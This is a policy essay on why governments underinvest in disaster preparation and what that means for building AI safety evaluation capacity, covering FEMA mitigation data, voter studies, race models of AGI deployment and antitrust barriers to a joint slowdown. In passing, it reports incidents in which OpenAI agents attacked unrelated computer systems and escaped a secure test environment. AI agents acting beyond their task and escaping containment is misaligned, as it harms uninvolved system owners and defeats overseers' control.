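Many of the wind grants paid for storm shelters, so it is reasonable to count lives saved. But the case for those grants then depends almost entirely on how many people the engineers expect to be in the shelters and what value they put on a life.

The selection of projects also raises the ratios. FEMA, the federal emergency agency, generally requires applicants to analyse a project's costs and benefits, according to GAO's *Federal Hazard Mitigation* (2026), so the worst projects presumably never enter the average. Returns also vary by state. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Data Highlight State-by-State Benefits of Federal Natural Disaster Mitigation Grants* (2019) gives the National Institute of Building Sciences' estimates as nearly $7 per dollar in Kansas and just over $3 in California. The institute's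 *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2019) discloses that the agencies that made the grants helped to pay for the research.

Even so, preparation would be worthwhile on average unless the estimates were several times too high. Relief also has returns. *Do Politics Shape Economic Recovery through Federal Disaster Assistance?* (Arora, Khaitan and Tran, 2026) finds that a dollar of disaster aid adds $1.79 to $1.98 to local economic output. But this measures extra output rather than avoided damage, so comparing the two numbers is not a sound way to choose between relief and preparation.

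None of these ratios can be applied to AI, because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate one. In the worked example, which uses illustrative numbers, building now costs 10 and prevents an expected loss of 20, a ratio of 2 to 1. A government with a fixed budget that believed the 6 to 1 figure should therefore buy flood defences first. The political evidence probably applies to AI better than the ratios do, since the same voters and politicians would be deciding.

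### Why preparation loses

The most familiar explanation is that voters have short memories, but a finding by Healy and Malhotra counts against it. If memories were short, spending just before an election should win more votes than earlier spending, yet it made little difference whether they counted one year of spending or three. Concern about a particular danger does fade, though. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of voters there named flood and hurricane protection as their top concern. The two questions differed, which explains part of the fall but surely not all of it.

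Politicians may instead be unable to claim credit for preventing a disaster, because people can see a relief payment but not the flood that a levee prevented. On this view, voters who like prevention still won't reward it unless somebody tells them about it. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) tested this in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* with a survey of 2,932 Americans. They described a governor who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for either prevention or relief. Spending on prevention increased support for the governor about three times as much as spending on relief. When asked directly, 69 per cent said they would put prevention first, and 20 per cent said relief.

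Favouring prevention is easy in a survey, where the governor is imaginary and the question supplies all the information, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 11 general-election referendums on disaster preparedness that state legislatures had put to voters between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82 per cent of them, compared with 75 per cent of all legislature-referred measures in general elections over a similar period. The sample is small, and legislatures probably chose favourable moments, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that voters dislike prevention. They don't contradict Healy and Malhotra, who studied votes for presidents, not voters' views on prevention.

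Voters might also be misinformed about the returns on preparation, in which case better information should raise support for it. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparation and relief. One randomly chosen group first read that more preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. A second group read about the kinds of relief that government can provide. A third group, which read neither, gave preparation $44 million on average. Reading about relief changed the average very little, while reading about Katrina raised it to about $50 million.

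The same respondents considered a local dam that would save $20 million in a flood expected once every ten years. Bechtel and Mannino randomly set its price at $2 million, $8 million or $14 million. Support was 68 on a 100-point scale at the lowest price and 63 at the highest, so price had only a small effect. Information also had a small effect, and people who had just read that preparation could have prevented 93 per cent of a loss still gave half the money to relief.

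Bechtel and Mannino found that respondents who had lived through disasters were no more supportive of preparation than anyone else. This held whether exposure was measured by people's own reports or by records of damage in their counties. More patient people were somewhat more supportive. *Preferences for Prevention* (2023) describes how people mistakenly assume that an expensive problem must have an expensive solution. If people assume this about AI, warnings that stress the size of the catastrophe could make a modest evaluation team look useless or unaffordable.

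Politicians may be wrong about what voters want. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed the public and state legislators. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, and both the public and legislators were open to spending more on preparedness. Yet legislators reported being less responsive to attentive voters on preparedness than on relief. According to Gilens and colleagues, the legislators also wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. If this misperception is the main problem, showing politicians good polling should change their behaviour. Short, one of Gilens's coauthors, draws that lesson in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026). He tells officials that a backlash is unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, has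 support from both parties, and its purpose is explained.

Underspending on prevention may persist even when voters are not confused about it. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) model voters who cannot observe politicians' motives and who rationally re-elect the incumbent despite knowing that the incumbent spends less on prevention than would be good for them. Prevention spending is easy to misuse, which is one reason to distrust it, but respondents in the survey by Gilens and colleagues did not find this a strong reason to prefer relief.

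| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Voters have short memories | Spending just before an election wins more votes | Mostly against, though concern about a danger fades |
| Nobody gets credit for a disaster that did not happen | Voters reward preparation once they hear about it | Good in surveys, thin in real elections |
| Voters underestimate the returns | Information about returns raises support | In favour, but the effect is small |
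| Politicians misjudge voters | Voters want preparation more than politicians think | Good in surveys |
| Voters distrust politicians | Voters tolerate neglect even when they know preparation pays | Weak so far |

The problem of credit seems the most convincing of these, because it explains why people favour prevention in surveys but ignore it when they vote in presidential elections. It is also likely to be worse for AI, because a town can see its levee, while an evaluation team's best result might be a dangerous ability that it found early and the developer quietly fixed. Both the team and the developer may have good reasons to keep that secret.

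### Recent budgets

Between 2015 and 2024, FEMA spent an average of about $2 billion a year on reducing future disaster damage, according to Rumbach's *Hazard mitigation is back baby*. This spending collapsed in 2025. FEMA announced in April that it was ending BRIC, its main programme for protecting communities before disasters. The president also stopped approving governors' requests for the mitigation grants that normally follow a disaster, a researcher said in Marketplace's *FEMA's futureproofing programs are in jeopardy* (2025). That grant programme had allocated nearly $18 billion to protect 185,000 properties, according to Scientific American's *Trump Quietly Halts Money to States for Preventing Disaster Damage*.

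States sued in July 2025. GAO records that FEMA invited applications again in March 2026, for fiscal years 2024 and 2025, and Rumbach sees signs that mitigation spending is returning. Money was easier to obtain for disasters that had already happened. A single budget measure in December 2024 provided $29 billion for them, according to *Resiliency and Pre-Disaster Mitigation* (2025), a paper by SmarterSafer, a coalition that campaigns for mitigation. That is more than 14 years of FEMA's average mitigation spending.

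An interruption in funding does more damage to an evaluation team than to a levee, and government AI safety bodies have small budgets to begin with. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, a third of the lowest estimate of what it cost to keep one standby vaccine plant ready for a year. The Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Britain's far larger funding for its own institute shows that a government can pay for preparation before a disaster if a prime minister wants it. A commentary published by Federal News Network in October 2026 argues that Washington is weakening the government capacity on which AI safety depends. Nobody knows how large these budgets should be, so this evidence doesn't prove they are too small. But when the US government ordered two Anthropic models restricted in June 2026,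 it lacked people who could check the reported flaw. One would expect this kind of gap if politicians gain nothing from preparation.

### If governments neglect preparation

People have drawn two lessons from this record. One is that anyone able to prepare early should do so, because the government probably won't. The other is that governments spend freely after a shock, so the best use of effort now is to have plans ready for that moment. Which lesson is better depends on *a*, the chance that the government acts on a warning, and on the kind of warning.

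Suppose that a real danger first produces a quiet warning, such as a finding by evaluators. Later it produces a public shock, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills people but falls well short of the catastrophe. The government acts on the finding with a chance of only 0.3, but capacity begun then has a 0.8 chance of being ready in time. If the government ignores the finding, it acts on the shock with a chance of 0.9, when the chance of being ready has fallen to 0.3. Waiting is then worth

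0.2 × [0.3 × (80 − 10) + 0.7 × 0.9 × (30 − 10)] = 6.7,

compared with 10 for building now. Overall, this government acts on 93 per cent of real dangers, which sounds reassuring. But in two thirds of those cases it starts only after the shock. A single average for *a* hides this, because the warnings that governments heed are often the ones that leave the least time.

The first lesson is that charities, AI companies and the few governments willing to pay can build testing teams and train evaluators without waiting for a reluctant legislature. They should favour capacity that works without a later government decision, such as a team that tests every new model and tells the developer what it finds. This is because the value of the standing core falls from 12.4 to 2.3 when the chance *a* falls from 1 to 0.3, even if every real danger brings a warning.

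A private funder cannot give itself the power to shut down a data centre, and people may not trust a team funded by AI companies when it reports that their models are safe. A government might also treat private testing as a reason to keep its own budget small. Private funding therefore does the most good where the government would otherwise do nothing, and some good elsewhere by making warnings easier to act on. If early findings were public, specific and confirmed by a second team, ministers would find them harder to ignore, and *a* would rise for warnings that come early enough to act on.

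### If money comes only after a shock

California's levees are the best example of the second lesson. In January 2005, experts called the flood risk in the Central Valley a "ticking time bomb" and the state's water department published a paper on how to respond, but little happened. Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in August, and in 2006 Californians approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control with 64 per cent of the vote. Even Los Angeles and Orange County, which most of the spending would not directly protect, voted in favour.

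Katrina was unusual, though. In Healy and Malhotra's data, ordinary disasters raised relief spending in the places they hit but had no clear effect on preparedness spending there. An AI incident would probably have to dominate the news for weeks to have the effect Katrina did, and planners cannot count on such an incident happening before the catastrophe.

A shock can also direct money to the wrong danger. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government paid for airport security and for firefighting grants intended mostly for terrorism. Other spending on preparing for natural disasters fell from $1.59 a person in the 2000 election cycle to $0.53 in the 2004 cycle. If the first AI disaster is a cyberattack, a legislature may fund cyber defence by cutting research on losing control of AI systems. Ready-made plans should therefore cover several kinds of shock and include the safety capacity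 that would be useful in all of them.

Attention may also fade before construction is finished. Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965 and led to a federal project to improve the levees. The project's completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, so it was unfinished when Hurricane Katrina hit. A plan for use after a shock should either commit the money at once, while legislators are still willing, or consist of work that takes no more than a year or two.

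In the example, suppose that plans of this kind raise the chance of being ready after a shock from 0.3 to 0.6. Suppose also that a rule agreed in advance, like the if-then commitments described earlier, raises the chance that the government acts on the early finding from 0.3 to 0.6. Before the cost of these preparations, waiting is worth:

| Preparation | Acts on the early finding | Ready in time after a shock | Value of waiting |
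|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% | 6.7 |
| Rule agreed in advance | 60% | 30% | 9.8 |
| Plans for the shock | 30% | 60% | 10.5 |
| Both | 60% | 60% | 12.0 |

Building now is still worth 10, so waiting becomes the better choice only if the plans work and cost little. Drafting a bill and a budget is cheap, but doubling the chance of being ready probably also takes some trained people, so governments would have to pay for part of the core before anyone is frightened.

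Plans could even make a government less willing to act early, since a minister with an emergency bill ready may feel safe ignoring the evaluators. If that cut the chance of acting on the finding from 30 to 10 per cent, waiting with plans would be worth 9.5, a little less than building now but well above the 6.7 from waiting without plans.

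## Whether anyone can wait while rivals advance

The companies and countries racing to develop AI largely decide how much time a government has to build safety capacity. If capacity takes two years to build, the worked example's illustrative numbers only just justify waiting when the danger arrives an average of four years after the warning. If racing cuts that average to two years, the government should build now. The case for waiting therefore depends partly on whether those companies and countries can slow down.

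### How a rival destroys the value of waiting

In Pindyck's widget factory example, building now was worth $300 and waiting a year was worth $386. Now suppose a second firm could build the same factory and the market has room for only one. Waiting is then better only if the firm is at least 78 per cent sure the market will still be open next year. The rival makes the same calculation, so both have reason to build today.

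The threat of a rival investing first, known as pre-emption, also lowers the price at which firms invest. If the price of widgets can still rise or fall by half next year, a firm with no rival should wait unless the price is already above about $125. With a rival, each firm has reason to build once the price passes $73, where the NPV is zero, because the second firm to build gets nothing. *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (2015) observes that mutual pre-emption destroys value, since both firms would do better if they could trust each other to wait.

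Competition does not always have this effect. *Strategic Irreversible Investment* (2024) finds one equilibrium (a set of strategies that no firm wants to change alone) in which pre-emption drives the NPV of every investment to zero. It also finds others in which firms hold back and keep some of the value of waiting. Which equilibrium occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

### The suicide region

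Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which failure would harm both players. Either can deploy AGI. The first to do so, the leader, pays a sunk cost I. With probability π the AGI is safe and produces a prize V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise, a catastrophe costs each player D. The expected payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

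follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. A player would rather lead than follow if the first line is larger than the second, and when one is subtracted from the other the catastrophe drops out:

(1 − 2S)πV > I.

Tan calls this the cancellation effect. Holding back does not protect a player, because the rival's AGI would harm the player as much as its own would.

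Deploying has a positive expected value for the leader only if (1 − S)πV is greater than I + (1 − π)D, which is a stricter condition. When V satisfies the first condition but not the second, the players are in what Tan calls the "suicide region", where each deploys as soon as it can although it expects to lose by doing so.

Suppose, again for illustration, that the AGI is safe with probability 0.8, the prize is 30, the sunk cost is 10 and the follower gets no share.

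| Loss to each player, D | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Advantage of leading | Each player's payoff if nobody deploys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | −20 | 14 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −186 | −200 | 14 | 0 |

A catastrophe ten times as large widens the suicide region but does not change the advantage of leading. The region covers prizes from 12.5 to 37.5 in the first row and from 12.5 to 262.5 in the second. Someone deciding for both players would count the loss to each, and so in the first row would wait until the prize reached 62.5.

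The race gets worse if each player thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. If a player believes that its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent, its advantage from leading is 24 in the first row and 114 in the second. The players most afraid of a catastrophe then have the strongest reason to race.

Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a disaster that people survive, will not slow the race. It may convince the players that D is larger than they thought, but D cancels out. Players who trust their own safeguards more than their rival's will speed up.

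Tan's main remedy is a liability that only the leader pays. If it is at least 2D (200 in the first row of the table), the leader waits as long as someone deciding for both players would. Tan admits that nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of global ruin, so the rule is useful mostly for disasters that people survive. Smaller liabilities help too. With a prize of 30, a liability of 70 is enough to remove the advantage of leading, because the leader has a 0.2 chance of paying it.

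The required deposit may be much smaller than Tan calculates. In Tan's equations, the leader loses the deposit only if the AGI proves unsafe, but under the scheme Tan describes, anyone who deploys without a safety certificate would lose it, whether or not harm follows. Losing 40 for certain deters a player as much as a one-in-five chance of losing 200. Such a scheme needs evaluators whose certificates people can trust.

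Sharing the prize also works. In the example, promising the follower 40 per cent of it has the same effect as a liability of 200.

### Testing the assumptions

The cancellation effect comes from comparing "I deploy" with "my rival deploys". It leaves out the possibility that nobody does. Let h be the chance that the rival holds back if this player does, and assume that a player who chooses to deploy gets there first. With no prize for the follower, holding back is better when

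h(1 − π)D > πV − I.

If D is 100, h must be above 70 per cent, but if D is 1,000, 7 per cent is enough. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters a great deal once there is any real chance that both players will wait.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, reaches a similar result. As Tan summarises it, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model describes the time before a race begins, and that once a race is under way each player should expect the other to deploy. That amounts to setting h at zero, which seems too pessimistic for companies whose leaders have publicly asked to slow down together.

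Unequal exposure has the same effect as a chance of restraint. Waiting is better if the follower would escape more than 70 per cent of the loss when D is 100, or more than 7 per cent when D is 1,000. Exposure is already unequal for disasters that people survive, because a company whose model caused one would face lawsuits and probably lose customers, while its rival might gain them. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with new safety laws. Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), but thinks liability is not enough on its own. The cancellation effect is most convincing for a catastrophe that leaves no survivors to bring lawsuits.

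Tan's players are also sovereign, so no authority above them can respond to a disaster. That assumption fits the United States and China, but not two American companies. In June 2026, for example, the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models within a day. Tan accepts that a warning shot would work if it led regulators to impose liability or share the prize, so the claim is that a disaster will not slow the race by itself.

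There is some evidence against even that. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down, one of which is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Fortune reported later in September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time, after its agents had again escaped a secure test environment. But a pause too short to make a company fall behind its rivals is a weak test of Tan's prediction.

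### Waiting for someone else to pay

Rivals in a race move too early because the first one gets the prize. With safety capacity, going second is often better, because a country can benefit from evaluators that another country pays for. *Quick or Persistent?* (2015) explains that a first-mover advantage leads to pre-emption, while a second-mover advantage leads to a war of attrition, in which each player accepts losses from delay in the hope that the other will give in.

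Suppose two countries face the danger in the worked example, which is real with probability 0.2. Either can build capacity for 10, and one country's capacity protects both. If each would lose 40 in a catastrophe, the capacity is worth 8 to each country and 16 to the two together. Building it would therefore benefit them jointly, but neither will pay 10 alone for a benefit of 8.

If each would lose 100, the capacity is worth 20 to each, so either would gain by building it alone. But each would rather the other did:

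| | The other country builds | The other country does not build |
|---|---|---|
| This country builds | 10 | 10 |
| This country does not build | 20 | 0 |

If the countries cannot agree on who pays, in one equilibrium each builds with probability one half, which leaves a 25 per cent chance that nobody builds. With ten countries in the same position, that chance rises to 46 per cent.

Delay is tempting for the same reason. Suppose countries can build capacity instantly and the danger has a 4 per cent chance of arriving in the next year. A country should then wait a year if it thinks the other country is at least 38 per cent likely to build by the end of that year. Both countries may believe this about each other and be wrong.

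The countries could change these incentives by splitting the cost, so that in the first case each would pay 5 for a benefit of 8. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, suggests that AI companies could similarly test models jointly and pool resources. A country or company may also gain something for itself by going first, such as a reputation for safety. Amodei says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and that those companies almost always take more interest in it afterwards. If such a reputation were worth 3, a player who gains 8 from the capacity itself would pay 10 for it. But this rewards only the practices recruits can see, and Mowshowitz worries that some recruits may name a practice just to fit in.

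Safety research that is published has to be paid for only once, although publishing it does not remove the temptation to let others pay and may increase it. In Tan's model, publishing can also take the players out of the suicide region without any agreement between them. Suppose that D is 100, the prize is 30, and one player finds a way to cut the danger from 20 to 10 per cent. If it publishes the method, leading is worth 7 instead of −6. The players still deploy slightly too early, because together they expect to lose 3. If it keeps the method secret, it has a new reason to race, since its own AGI really is safer than its rival's.

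### The attempt to slow down together

Many people inside the leading AI companies wanted a joint slowdown in 2026. Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that by the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development. On 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly voiced agreement the same day.

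Six days later, four of the companies' chatbot subscribers sued them (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own. No ruling has been reported.

Felstead (2026) had described the legal problem in June in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. American courts normally weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they condemn some kinds, including agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. A joint pause looks like one of these. Commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating would make a pause more likely to hold, but they would also be evidence of an agreement. Courts may also reject safety as a defence, as the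 Supreme Court did when an association of engineers claimed that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

So a company can lawfully pause alone, which Felstead thinks would accomplish little, but it risks years of litigation if it makes a binding promise to its rivals. The law thus keeps h low in the earlier formula. Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop at specified levels of capability, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring by doing so.

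The companies' request for an antitrust exemption has met strong resistance. Senators tried to add one to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

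The suspicion is reasonable. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that froze the companies' present positions would benefit the leader most and give the others the most reason to cheat.

An exemption may also be unnecessary for much of the work. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presents a debate over whether such cooperation fits within existing law or needs clearer guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for joint testing, but a binding pause is harder to protect with guidance because private plaintiffs can sue regardless of what regulators say.

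The companies instead got a voluntary accord, which six of them signed with President Trump at the end of September. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord may improve safety practices, but it gives no company reason to believe its rivals will wait.

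These events count against Tan's assumption that racers cannot hope for restraint, since the leaders of four rival companies said publicly that they wanted it. They also show that wanting restraint is far from having a pause that anyone can rely on. Even a full exemption would solve only part of the problem, because American law cannot bind Chinese developers. Unless China slowed down too, American companies could safely slow down together only for about as long as their lead lasted.

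Any such agreement would need inspections. Anthropic's conditions for a pause include a way for each developer to check that the others have stopped, and rules on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Tan expects inspections to slow the early part of a race, because a player who can see that its rival is far behind has no reason to rush. Near the end, inspections could make the players speed up, unless the loser is sure of a share of the prize.

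Inspectors take time to train, so a government that wants the option to pause has to pay for them before it knows whether it will need to pause. In an earlier example, delaying the danger by one more year raised the chance of being ready from 37 to 61 per cent, which is worth 4.8 to a government that waits. Inspectors who made such a pause 10 percentage points more likely would be worth about 0.5, even if the government built nothing else before the warning.
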